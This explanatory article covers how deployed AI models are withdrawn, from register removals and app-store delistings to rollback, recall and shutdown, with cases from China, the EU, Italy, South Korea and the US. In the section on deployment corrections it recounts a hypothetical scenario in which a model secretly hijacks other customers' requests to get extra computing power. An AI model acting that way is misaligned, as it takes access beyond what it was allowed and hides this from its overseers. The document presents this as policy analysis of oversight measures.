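# Withdrawing deployed AI systems: deregistration, takedown, rollback, retirement and recall

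## What does it mean to withdraw an AI system?

Withdrawing an AI system means ending or limiting access to a system that people already use. Governments and companies withdraw systems for reasons including software faults, breaches of the law, and the routine replacement of old products. In June 2026, for example, a US government order took two models made by Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide.

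How much a withdrawal can achieve depends first on where the model runs. A provider can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, but it can't remove copies that people have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it offered through ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, which it released for download later that year and which people now download more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. When it released the model, OpenAI warned in its *gpt-oss model card* that determined attackers could retrain the released models for harm and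 that it would then be unable "to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access".

### Models, systems and weights

The difference between a "model" and a "system" matters for withdrawal, though people often use the words interchangeably, usually without harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation, and a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface, so that people can use them. For example, ChatGPT is a system, and in early 2023 the model inside it was GPT-3.5. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

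The boundary between model and system is less settled than those definitions suggest. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms in academic papers, laws and technical standards, but only 43 of "AI model". They propose that the model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture (the structure that determines how the parameters work together), and that the interface and everything else around the model belong to the system.

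In one case that Sun and colleagues discuss, the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT from operating in Italy in 2023, objecting to how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. But the ban had restricted the service, while the objection was partly about training, and whatever GPT-3.5 had learned from the disputed data may well have stayed in its weights throughout. A company can also defend itself by distinguishing between the parts of a system. When regulators argued that the facial recognition firm Clearview AI violated privacy rights, Clearview replied that its algorithm was a neutral component, technically separate from its database of faces. It continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, which Sun and colleagues attribute mainly to differences in privacy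 law.

### Who holds the weights

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access to a model, starting with models that no outsider can use. Next come models that people can use only through an app, then models that other software can query through a programming interface (API). Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, while the weights stay with the provider. The remaining levels let users download the weights, with or without the training data and code.

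Whether the weights have left the developer's hands matters far more for withdrawal than any other difference in how a model is released. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws a boundary there. Before that point, a developer can update safety filters, revoke access, monitor the model's use or shut it down entirely. Afterwards, the developer can do none of these things. A hosted model is still within the boundary because it runs on servers its provider controls or contracts for, and users send it requests without ever holding the weights. An open-weight model is past it because anyone may download the weights.

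A partner company may also run a hosted model for its own customers, using its own copy of the weights. The developer then needs that partner's cooperation to switch the model off everywhere. Weights can also be leaked or stolen, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025.

An open-weight model can still be partly withdrawn after release. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take it down, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier for many casual misusers. A more determined person can look for a copy that someone else has stored or uploaded elsewhere.

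People can also modify their copies of a model, creating what are called forks. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune them for another purpose, merge them with another model, strip out safety mechanisms, compress them to run on cheaper machines, and pass the result on, all without the developer's help or knowledge. Taking down the original model does not remove these forks.

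A derived model is a new model trained in substantial part on another model's outputs, weights or internal representations. The common method is distillation, in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, so models derived from a hosted model can remain in use after it is withdrawn, even if nobody outside the company ever saw its weights. Whether a derived model also inherits the fault that led to the withdrawal probably varies a good deal from case to case.

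### Seven kinds of withdrawal

Some withdrawal measures change a record about the AI system, some block a way of accessing it, and some act on the machine that runs the model.

| Measure | Who acts | What the measure acts on | What remains usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deregistration**: removing an algorithm or AI service from an official register | The authority that keeps the register, by its own decision or at the provider's request | The register entry | The software itself, unless the provider also stops it |
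| **Delisting**: removing an app from an app store | The store's operator, sometimes at a government's demand | The store listing | Installed copies, and any website that offers the same service |
| **Network blocking**: cutting the connection between users and a service | Internet providers, usually on a government's order | The network route | The service for everyone outside the block or able to get around it; any copy that runs offline |
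| **Suspension**: a withdrawal meant to be temporary | The provider, by choice or under an order | Access to the server | The weights, which the provider keeps so that it can restore access |
| **Rollback**: replacing a faulty model version with an earlier one | The provider | The version that the server runs | The earlier version |
| **Retirement**: the planned end of access to an older model, after a notice period called deprecation | The provider | Access to the server | Newer models, and the old weights if the provider keeps them |
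| **Recall**: taking a system back from people who already have it, or disabling it where they have it | The provider, by choice or under an order | Copies in users' hands, including weights files | Every copy that the provider cannot reach |

Deregistration, delisting and network blocking all leave the model running. Their practical effect depends, for example, on whether the provider shuts down its servers after losing its registration, or whether users can get around a block. It also depends on how the app is designed. Many AI apps rely on a model running on a remote server, so the provider can end the service on every phone by shutting down that server. Delisting the app does not by itself end the service. An app that includes the model's weights can keep working without a server.

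Suspension and retirement may look identical to a user at first, since requests stop working in both cases. The difference is that a suspension comes with conditions for restoring access. If nobody ever meets those conditions, the suspension amounts to a retirement without the notice period.

Recall varies in difficulty more than the other forms of withdrawal. A provider can disable a hosted model for all users at once by shutting down the server, and the users have nothing to hand back. If people have downloaded the weights, the provider can only publish a warning, ask them to delete the file, and rely on their goodwill.

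### Recall and withdrawal in EU law

The EU's AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, uses two of these words in a narrower sense, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the official definitions. Point 16 defines a recall as any measure that aims at the "return to the provider", "taking out of service" or "disabling the use" of a system already supplied to deployers. Point 17 defines a withdrawal as any measure that aims to stop a system "in the supply chain" from reaching the market. Taking an app out of a store comes close to an EU withdrawal, and disabling the installed copies would be a recall.

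The Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Read literally, the EU definition of recall therefore covers taking systems back from businesses, public bodies and other professional users, but not from a private person using a chatbot at home. Because the definition uses the word "aiming", a measure counts as a recall based on its purpose, and it can be a recall in law even if most copies survive it.

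Both definitions also cover only AI systems. But under the European Commission's *Article 93* text, as consolidated on 27 July 2026, the Commission may ask providers of general-purpose models to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Act doesn't define "withdraw" or "recall" for models. It is hard to read "system" as shorthand for both systems and models, because the definitions of "placing on the market" and "making available on the market", a few lines earlier, explicitly mention general-purpose AI models. Recital 97 of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, also states that models are not AI systems on their own. The EU amended Article 3 in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amended version, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, adds definitions for small and mid-sized companies but leaves points 16 and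 17 unchanged.

The definitions of recall and withdrawal seem to be left over from an earlier design of the Act. According to CERRE (2025), a think tank that studies regulation in Europe, legislators originally built the Act around AI systems and their providers. Large general-purpose models emerged during the negotiations, and legislators added a parallel set of rules for them.

The gap may matter little for a hosted model. The Commission could borrow the system definitions by analogy, and "taking out of service" would describe a server shutdown well enough. It is less clear what a provider of open weights would have to do. Removing the download page fits the EU sense of withdrawal. Recall would need a way to disable files on other people's machines, and "return to the provider" makes little sense for a file, since sending it back leaves the original in place.

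### The deployment-corrections scale

A provider rarely has to choose between leaving a model alone and switching it off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out the range of steps in between, and later proposals for graduated withdrawal go back largely to their paper. They wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and borrowed their approach from the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. (The list itself draws heavily on earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues on safety controls for deployed models.) A deployment correction is any step a developer takes after release to reduce a model's risk. O'Brien and colleagues sort these steps into five groups:

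- **Limits on users:** blocking particular people or groups, or admitting only those on an approved list.
- **Limits on frequency:** capping the number of prompts, function calls, users or applications.
- **Limits on capabilities:** filtering outputs, shortening the text a model can take into account at once, ending customers' ability to fine-tune it, or restricting how far it can act on its own.
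- **Limits on uses:** prohibiting high-stakes applications, or cutting the model off from tools such as web browsing.
- **Shutdown:** removing the model from the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, destroying the model and its data, or barring its return until independent reviewers approve.

Developers can combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a user asks a model to develop a universal antiviral drug, and the model secretly hijacks other customers' requests to gain the extra computing power it needs. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of requests start to return unrelated answers. This exceeds an automatic limit of 3% unsatisfactory responses, so the system cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that someone or something has hacked the service, and its leader orders a full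 shutdown without waiting for the chief executive to wake up. The company then declines to restore an earlier version because it does not yet know whether the older models would behave the same way.

The main argument for having so many steps is that shutdown is disruptive. It can break every product that customers have built on a model, and the damage could be severe where those products serve hospitals or power grids. It also hands business to competitors who may be less careful. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers could have come to depend on them. They worry that companies will hesitate much longer before withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses rely on. Milder corrections let a company act early, while there is still little evidence of a problem.

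A follow-up to the paper, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), describes the same measures as a spectrum, and Lieu (2026) adopted the phrase "graduated deployment-corrections framework" in *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill for the US House of Representatives. But these measures depend on the developer still controlling access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues call the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open models. This applies to both mild and drastic measures, because a developer cannot cap the prompts sent to a copy on someone else's computer or shut that copy down.

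### Three tests

Measures as unlike as a deleted register entry and a server shutdown need some common yardstick, and three tests supply one.

An observed fault, a breach of law, a government order or a date in a product plan can trigger a withdrawal. The trigger determines what the withdrawal has to fix. In the Italian case, the complaint concerned training data, and blocking the service could do little about that.

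Withdrawals differ in speed and completeness. Speed can be measured from when the company learned of the fault or from when it decided to act. A company that switches off a model within an hour of deciding to do so may have known about the fault for weeks. A withdrawal is incomplete if the service remains available in some countries or if some users keep their access, like the essential users in the scenario above.

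**What survived?** Installed apps, downloaded weights, forks, derived models and the provider's own stored copy can all remain after a withdrawal. A site can remove a model's download page quickly and completely, but copies people have already downloaded will still run. Whether survival is a failure depends on the type of withdrawal. A suspension only makes sense if the provider keeps the weights, but a recall is incomplete while users still have working copies.

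## What does removing an algorithm from an official register do?

Deregistration leaves the software running, so its effect depends on the consequences of not being registered in each country. China requires many AI services to be registered, and a provider that isn't registered risks a warning, a fine or an order to take its service offline. The Dutch and British registers exist mainly to inform the public, so a government body could delete an entry and keep using the algorithm.

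### Who has to file in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs its filing system under three sets of rules. The oldest, the algorithmic recommendation provisions, took effect in March 2022. They cover algorithms that rank items, filter search results, dispatch work and generate content, as well as recommendation feeds (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022).

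A provider has to file only if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The provisions define neither phrase, although a 2018 rule on security assessments gives forums, chat groups, livestreams and short videos as examples. The test concerns a service's reach into public debate, so an algorithm that routes parcels inside a warehouse would presumably fall outside it, no matter how badly it worked.

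Rules followed in January 2023 for "deep synthesis", which is technology that generates text, voices, music, images or virtual characters. Han Kun (2026), a Chinese law firm, notes that these rules also require companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service ("technical supporters") to file.

A third set of rules, the CAC's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), has applied since August 2023 to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that don't offer their models to the public there are exempt. This limits what removal from the register could achieve, because a company that lost its entry could apparently still use its model in-house.

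### Filing and registration

Providers file ordinary algorithms after launch. Under Article 24 of the 2022 provisions, a provider has ten working days from the start of the service to submit its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to make public. The CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to respond. Under Article 25, it must grant the filing if the documents are complete and issue a number, which the provider must display on its website or app.

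Generative services also go through a second procedure, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call a "dual filing" requirement. According to the *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large-Model Filing and Registration* from Guangzhou's industry bureau, the provider applies to the provincial internet office, which passes the application to the national CAC. A developer whose app merely calls a model that someone else has already filed needs only registration, a lighter procedure with the local office.

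The rules are less clear about when the second filing is due. According to *Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment Requirements for Generative AI Services* (Xie and Zhao, 2023), Article 17 of the generative AI measures requires a security assessment and then refers back to the 2022 provisions, which allow a ten-day grace period. But the Guangzhou guide calls the procedure a filing for "going online", which suggests that officials expect providers to finish it before launch.

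### What an unfiled service may not do

Chinese legal scholars disagree about the legal status of algorithm filing. If filing is a kind of licence, a provider that loses it ought to lose the right to operate. If it is only a record, an unfiled provider has merely failed to meet an administrative requirement. Liu (2025) reviews the dispute in *Difficulties and Improvements in the Filing Obligation of Algorithmic Recommendation Service Providers* and argues for treating filing as an "administrative fact", roughly an official act with no legal effect of its own.

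The penalties in the 2022 provisions fit Liu's reading fairly well. Under Article 31, a provider that fails to file receives a warning or public criticism and a deadline to correct the failure. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, the authorities order it to temporarily suspend "information updates" and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). Any other law that covers the case takes priority, but Article 31 itself does not require an unfiled service to close.

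An unlicensed service can disappear anyway, because other companies refuse to carry it. Xie and Zhao report that on 31 July 2023 a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services in China. The operator told developers that their apps lacked the required permits and pointed them to the deep synthesis rules. The generative AI measures had not yet taken effect.

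The CAC's *Revised Draft Measures for the Management of Internet Information Services*, published in July 2026, would make this kind of refusal compulsory for internet services in general. Nobody could offer such a service without approval from the telecommunications authority, and companies that connect services to the internet would have to check the approval number and turn away anyone without one. Losing that approval could therefore cut a service off. The 2022 algorithm provisions put no comparable duty on hosting companies, so losing an algorithm filing does not automatically cut a service off.

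### Deregistration and revocation

Chinese law has two words for removing a filing, and Toner and colleagues translate both as "cancel".

The first, 注销 (*zhuxiao*), is ordinary deregistration, which closes the file. A provider that ends its service must apply for it within 20 working days and make "appropriate arrangements". If the provider fails to apply, the internet office deregisters the service under Article 33. The office also deregisters a service when authorities have punished the provider for grave violations by ordering its website to close or revoking its business licence.

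The second, 撤销 (*chexiao*), is the revocation of a filing that the provider obtained by hiding relevant facts or submitting false documents. The provider also receives a warning or public criticism and, in serious cases, the same fines and suspension of updates as for failing to file.

Removing an entry from the register does little by itself to stop a service. When an office deregisters a service, the provider has normally already closed it or the business has already received another penalty, so the office is mostly updating its records. Revocation may remove the entry while the service is still running, but Article 33 does not require the service to shut down. The provider is then presumably treated as unfiled and has to file again honestly or face the penalties in Article 31.

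### How many entries has China removed?

The CAC's regular filing figures do not show how many entries the regulator has removed, or how many of those removals were routine closures rather than penalties. The table gives the published totals for generative AI since the end of 2024.

| Period | New filings | Total filed | New registrations | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2024 | | 302 | | 105 |
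| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 | 435 |
| January to June 2026 | 240 | 988 | 163 | 598 |
| July and August 2026 | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 |
| September and October 2026 | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

The starting point comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* (2024), and the 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The additions for the first half of 2026 combine three two-month counts. Two come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and a later entry in the same series, and the third comes from Yicai's *988 Generative AI Services Had Completed Filing by 30 June* (2026).

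In every row, the new total equals the old total plus the additions, with nothing subtracted. The CAC probably counts every service that has ever completed the procedure, since it seems very unlikely that no provider closed a filed service in 22 months in such a fast-moving market. If so, a company could close its chatbot, or lose its filing for lying, without changing the total. In its most recent notice, *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026), the CAC reported a change to one provider's filing details but mentioned no removals.

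Provincial figures also consist of additions and running totals. Beijing had 296 filed services by 24 August 2026, including 17 new ones, according to Jiemian's *Beijing Adds 17 Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). Neither number is a count of the services still operating.

A few of the filed services also run partly or wholly on users' phones. Three were filed in September and October, and Yicai's *124 Generative AI Services Completed Filing in July and August* (2026) counted seven more in the two months before. Removing a filing does not delete model weights that are already on a phone.

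In November 2026 the CAC replaced its separate systems for algorithms and blockchain services with a single website, which also handles generative AI and deep synthesis. The CAC's *Notice on the Launch of the Filing System for New Internet Technologies and Applications* (2026) presents the site as a place where the public can look up filings. If the site listed the date and reason for each removal, readers could tell routine closures from penalties.

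### Enforcement against unfiled services

Chinese regulators seem to act directly on a service when they want to stop it. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against abuses in AI applications, including failure to file or register large models, weak content filters, data poisoning and missing labels on AI-generated material. Economic Daily reported in *Central Cyberspace Authority Acts on Disorder in AI Applications* (2026) that the authorities had removed more than six million items of illegal content by July, but this figure does not show how many unfiled services closed. A second phase was under way by September (Wang, *Second Phase of the Campaign Against Disorder in AI Applications*, 2026).

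Xinhua's *Cyberspace Administration Publishes Recent Enforcement Cases* (2026) describes ten cases, two of which concern generative AI. A company in Sichuan ran a chat and image-generation service as a mini-program inside the messaging app WeChat. It had not labelled its AI-generated content or met the security assessment requirements, and regulators ordered it to take the mini-program offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that relayed users' questions to several large models. It had also skipped the assessment, but regulators only warned it, ordered it to correct the problem and told it to deal strictly with those responsible.

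The summaries give no reason why one service had to close and the other could stay up. The Sichuan company had also broken the labelling rules, which may have counted against it, but breaking those rules does not always lead to closure. In April 2026 regulators found labelling violations at the video editor CapCut, the character app Catbox and the image and video generator Dreamina. They summoned the operators, ordered corrections and issued warnings, China Daily reported. Deregistration was not among the measures listed for these three services or the two earlier ones.

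### Registers that only inform the public

Amsterdam opened a public algorithm register in 2020, and the Dutch government opened a national one in December 2022. Public bodies use both registers to describe their algorithms, such as those used to prioritise reports of litter or illegal holiday rentals. British departments publish similar descriptions under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard.

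Deleting an algorithm's register entry has no direct effect on its use because the entry never authorised anything. A city's power to use an algorithm comes from the laws that govern its work, and the software does not check the register before it runs. Deletion can also harm residents by removing information they would need to challenge the algorithm. It is better to keep the entry and mark the algorithm as no longer in use, and the Dutch national register has a label for this.

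The EU's database for high-risk AI systems is an intermediate case. Under the AI Act, providers must register most systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and access to benefits. Each entry must include the system's status, which can be "recalled", so a recall should normally appear as an update to the entry. If someone deleted the entry, a private company already using the system could keep using it.

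A system's absence from the EU database can still have legal consequences. Article 26 forbids public authorities from using a high-risk system if they find, when planning to use it, that the provider has not registered it. Article 83 lets national regulators demand that the provider register, and if the provider still does not, they must restrict the system or have it withdrawn or recalled. These rules target providers that never registered, and they apply less clearly when someone has deleted a valid entry for a system already in service.

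### Why governments cancel their own algorithms

If public registers don't end the use of algorithms, cases where governments stopped using them may show what does. For *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab looked for automated decision systems that governments had paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, the UK and the US. They asked experts in each country for examples and searched news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020. They found 61 cases, studied 12 in depth (four each in policing, child welfare and fraud detection) and interviewed 23 people.

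In 31 of the 61 cases, a government or agency withdrew a system it had put into use. In nine it stopped the system after a pilot, and in three during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on police use of facial recognition.

The researchers recorded every factor that seemed to contribute to each decision, so the counts overlap and add up to well over 61.

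| Factor in the decision | Cases |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Government decision about procurement or ownership | 6 |
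| A company's decision to stop offering the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Removal from a register is not on the list. Doubts about whether the system worked came up most often, ahead of worries about privacy or bias. Outside pressure seems to have mattered more once a system was running. Of the 31 systems that governments stopped after putting them into use, 17 had received critical or investigative media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge.

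These proportions may not be representative, because the team could only find cancellations that had left a public trace. That probably inflates the share involving journalists, campaigners and courts, since an agency that quietly dropped a disappointing tool would be easy to miss. More than half the cases (33) also came from North America. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that their list may not be exhaustive and that patterns are hard to establish without government registers of such systems. A register could not make agencies stop using a system, but it could help by recording what they use and when they stop.

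The case studies also suggest that withdrawal can be slow. Redden and colleagues date the Los Angeles police's involvement with PredPol, which predicted where crime would occur, from 2009 to 2020. Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for claiming back welfare payments, lasted from 2016 to 2019.

### How a court ended SyRI

One of the 12 case studies is System Risk Indication (SyRI), which the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment could use from 2014 to 2020. SyRI linked personal data from different public bodies, such as records of work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts. It compared the combined data with a risk model and flagged people for possible fraud investigations. The government kept the model and its risk indicators secret, and nobody had to tell people that SyRI had processed their data.

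Civil society groups sued the Dutch state over SyRI in 2018, and the District Court of The Hague ruled in their favour on 5 February 2020. The court accepted that the state had a legitimate interest in fighting fraud. But it held that the legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the system was too opaque for anyone to check whether the intrusion was justified. It declared the legislation non-binding, and the government did not appeal.

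The ruling forced officials to stop running SyRI because it removed the legal basis for linking the data. No national algorithm register existed at the time, but an entry would have made little difference. If the ministry had deleted it, the statute would still have allowed officials to run the system.

The ruling left the underlying data in the separate databases of the bodies that had collected it. It also left the Dutch parliament free to legislate again, and in 2024 parliament adopted a broader law, nicknamed "Super SyRI" by opponents, on data processing by partnerships of public bodies.

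## What do app-store removals and national blocks achieve?

App-store removals and national blocks leave the model running, and they have worked mostly as a way to pressure companies in negotiations with regulators. When regulators used measures like these against ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok between 2023 and 2026, the company usually made some changes and users regained access.

### Which routes each measure closes

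People can reach a hosted model through a newly downloaded app, an app they installed earlier, a website, the API, or another company's product that uses the model.

| Measure | New downloads | Installed apps | Website | API | Other companies' products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from one country's app stores | Closed | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Network block by internet providers | Open, but the app cannot connect | Closed | Closed | Closed if the block covers its address | Usually open |
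| Provider shuts out users in one country | Usually closed | Closed | Closed | The provider decides | Open if the API is |
| Ban inside government agencies | Closed on official devices | Closed on official devices | Closed on official networks | Closed for official use | Closed if the ban covers them |

Removing an app from a country's app stores does not quite stop new installs. The stores decide which apps to offer mainly by the country of a user's account, so someone with a foreign account can still download a removed app, and Android users can install apps from outside Google Play.

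Internet providers often block a service by refusing to look up the address behind its domain name. Users can get around this by switching to a different lookup service or by using a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another server, often in another country. Other companies' products that use the model usually keep working during a network block because those companies' servers, often abroad, contact the model, so the user never connects to the blocked address.

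### Italy's orders against Replika and ChatGPT

In 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to order the companies behind two chatbots to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The companies could hardly comply without blocking those people from using the chatbots. The Garante did not order app stores or internet providers to do anything in either case.

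The first order, in February 2023, concerned Replika, a companion chatbot made by the US company Luka. The Garante was worried about children and emotionally vulnerable users, and Replika had no real age check. The authority suspended the order that June on conditions that included age checks at registration, and in April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million.

The ChatGPT order followed on 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach that let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users itself. In April the Garante set out its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data for training and let people object to that use, including people who had never used ChatGPT. It also had to base the training on consent or legitimate interests instead of a contract with users, and to ask users their age. ChatGPT returned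 on 28 April. None of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain the model.

The block also left OpenAI's API available. Lorenzo Cella, an Italian developer, soon launched PizzaGPT, a website that passed Italians' questions to GPT-3.5 through the API, so anyone in Italy could keep using much the same model.

After investigating for another year and a half, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis" and for not properly informing people, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

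PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reports that the judgment rested almost entirely on one procedural point. A company whose main establishment is in an EU country answers chiefly to that country's regulator. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the Garante banned ChatGPT, but had one in Ireland by the time of the fine. The court therefore held that the Garante had no power to judge OpenAI. As PPC Land noted after the full reasoning appeared in May 2026, this did not clear OpenAI of wrongdoing.

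OpenAI changed how it treated users in response to the emergency order, which took effect within a day or so. The long investigation that followed led to a fine that OpenAI never had to pay. A company with no EU establishment, such as DeepSeek, could rely less on the court's reasoning.

### DeepSeek in Italy

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its chatbot app worldwide on 15 January 2025, and millions of people downloaded it within days. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind the app how they handled Italians' data. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante called this reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and announced an order against them (Garante privacy, *Intelligenza artificiale*, 2025).

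Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) imposes a "definitive" limitation on processing the data of people in Italy. The order rests on Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets a data protection authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. The limitation took effect as soon as the companies received the order and has no end date, although the Garante reserved the right to decide differently after a full investigation.

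DeepSeek voluntarily removed its app from the Italian stores after 29 January, according to a later decision by the AGCM, Italy's competition and consumer authority. D'Ottavio noted in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* that the website still worked on the day of the order, when the app had already gone from both stores. The AGCM describes the web chat as accessible from Italy since November 2023.

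DeepSeek withdrew the app but left the website up, so anyone in Italy who used the site was presumably still sending personal data to DeepSeek, which the Garante had prohibited. OpenAI had blocked Italian users when it received a similar order, but the Garante had little leverage over DeepSeek, which had no offices outside China.

The AGCM obtained more cooperation from DeepSeek than the Garante did by demanding less. It opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek did not adequately warn users that its chatbot could produce false information. DeepSeek had told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy, but it offered the AGCM binding commitments to improve its warnings, and the AGCM closed the case in return (Reuters, *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek*, 2026). The AGCM accepted the commitments on 16 December 2025 and gave the company 90 days to carry them out, according to PPC Land. It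 was thus negotiating better warnings for users whose data the Garante had forbidden DeepSeek to process.

It is unclear whether the Garante's order still has any practical effect. ECC-Net Italia, a consumer advice service, states that DeepSeek's service returned after the company made commitments on data protection. That account is doubtful because it fits ChatGPT's return in 2023 much better than it fits the AGCM's decision, which describes the app as removed and the website as available throughout.

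### South Korea's suspension

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) also got the app out of the stores quickly, by agreement with DeepSeek. The company paused downloads while it worked with the commission on privacy concerns, and the app left the Korean versions of both stores on the evening of 15 February 2025, according to PBS NewsHour's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025).

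The suspension could slow the app's spread, but it left existing users to protect themselves. The PIPC told the public that it covered only new downloads, and that people who already had the app or used the website faced no restriction, Asia Business Daily reported. It urged those users not to type personal information into the chatbot until the PIPC had finished its review.

In April the commission announced that DeepSeek had transferred users' data and prompts without permission when it launched in South Korea. Geo News' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025) reports that the app returned to the stores on 28 April, a few days after the announcement and 72 days after it left. By then DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy, published a Korean version and stated that it processed personal information in line with Korean law.

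DeepSeek had accepted only some of the South Korean commission's recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Still, South Korea got written changes from the company in under three months, while Italy's stricter order seems to have produced none on data protection.

### Berlin's report to Apple and Google

The Berlin data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, tried to act against DeepSeek through the app stores. On 6 May 2025 she asked the company to remove its apps from the German stores, stop transferring users' data to China or meet the legal requirements for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these. Matussek reported in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal* that a fine would have been pointless because Berlin could not enforce it in China.

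On 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. The commissioner relied on Article 46(1) of the GDPR, which requires safeguards when personal data leaves the EU for a country, such as China, whose protections the EU has not recognised as adequate. The commissioner argued that Chinese authorities have extensive access to data held by Chinese companies, and that DeepSeek's users have no enforceable rights in China.

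Article 16 lets anyone report illegal content to a platform, which must consider the report and decide what to do but doesn't have to agree. In August Google said it did not intend to remove the app, while Apple had not answered, according to Pulse-Z's *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI* (2025). Both companies had refused by the end of the year, according to the commissioner's annual report, *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit*. The app, the installed copies and the website stayed available in Germany.

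The commissioner's office had put itself in much the same position as any user who reports a post. Its next step was to be a complaint under Article 20 of the DSA, through each platform's own complaints system. If that failed, the office could take the dispute to an out-of-court settlement body under Article 21, but those bodies cannot impose a binding decision on a platform either.

The legal scholar Theodore Christakis thinks Berlin chose the wrong legal tool. In an article summarised in Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*, Christakis argues that a notice under Article 16 of the DSA pushes Apple and Google into judging complicated privacy disputes. An order under Article 9 would be binding, and the companies could appeal it. Christakis would reserve such orders as a last resort against uncooperative companies with no base in the EU, a description that fits DeepSeek.

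Christakis also doubts that DeepSeek broke the rule Berlin cited, because under European guidelines a foreign company that collects data directly from users in the EU is not making a "transfer". This objection seems weaker than the first. The commissioner also alleged that DeepSeek passes the data to other Chinese companies that process it for DeepSeek, and that looks much more like a transfer.

### The US order on federal agencies

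A US federal order covers more routes to DeepSeek than any other measure against it, but applies to the fewest people. KIberblick's *USA verbannen DeepSeek aus allen Bundesbehörden* (2026) reports that the US government published the order, which removes DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies, on 20 October 2026. Individual agencies had been blocking the app since 2025. The Department of Homeland Security issued the new order under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. It bars agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove the ones they have.

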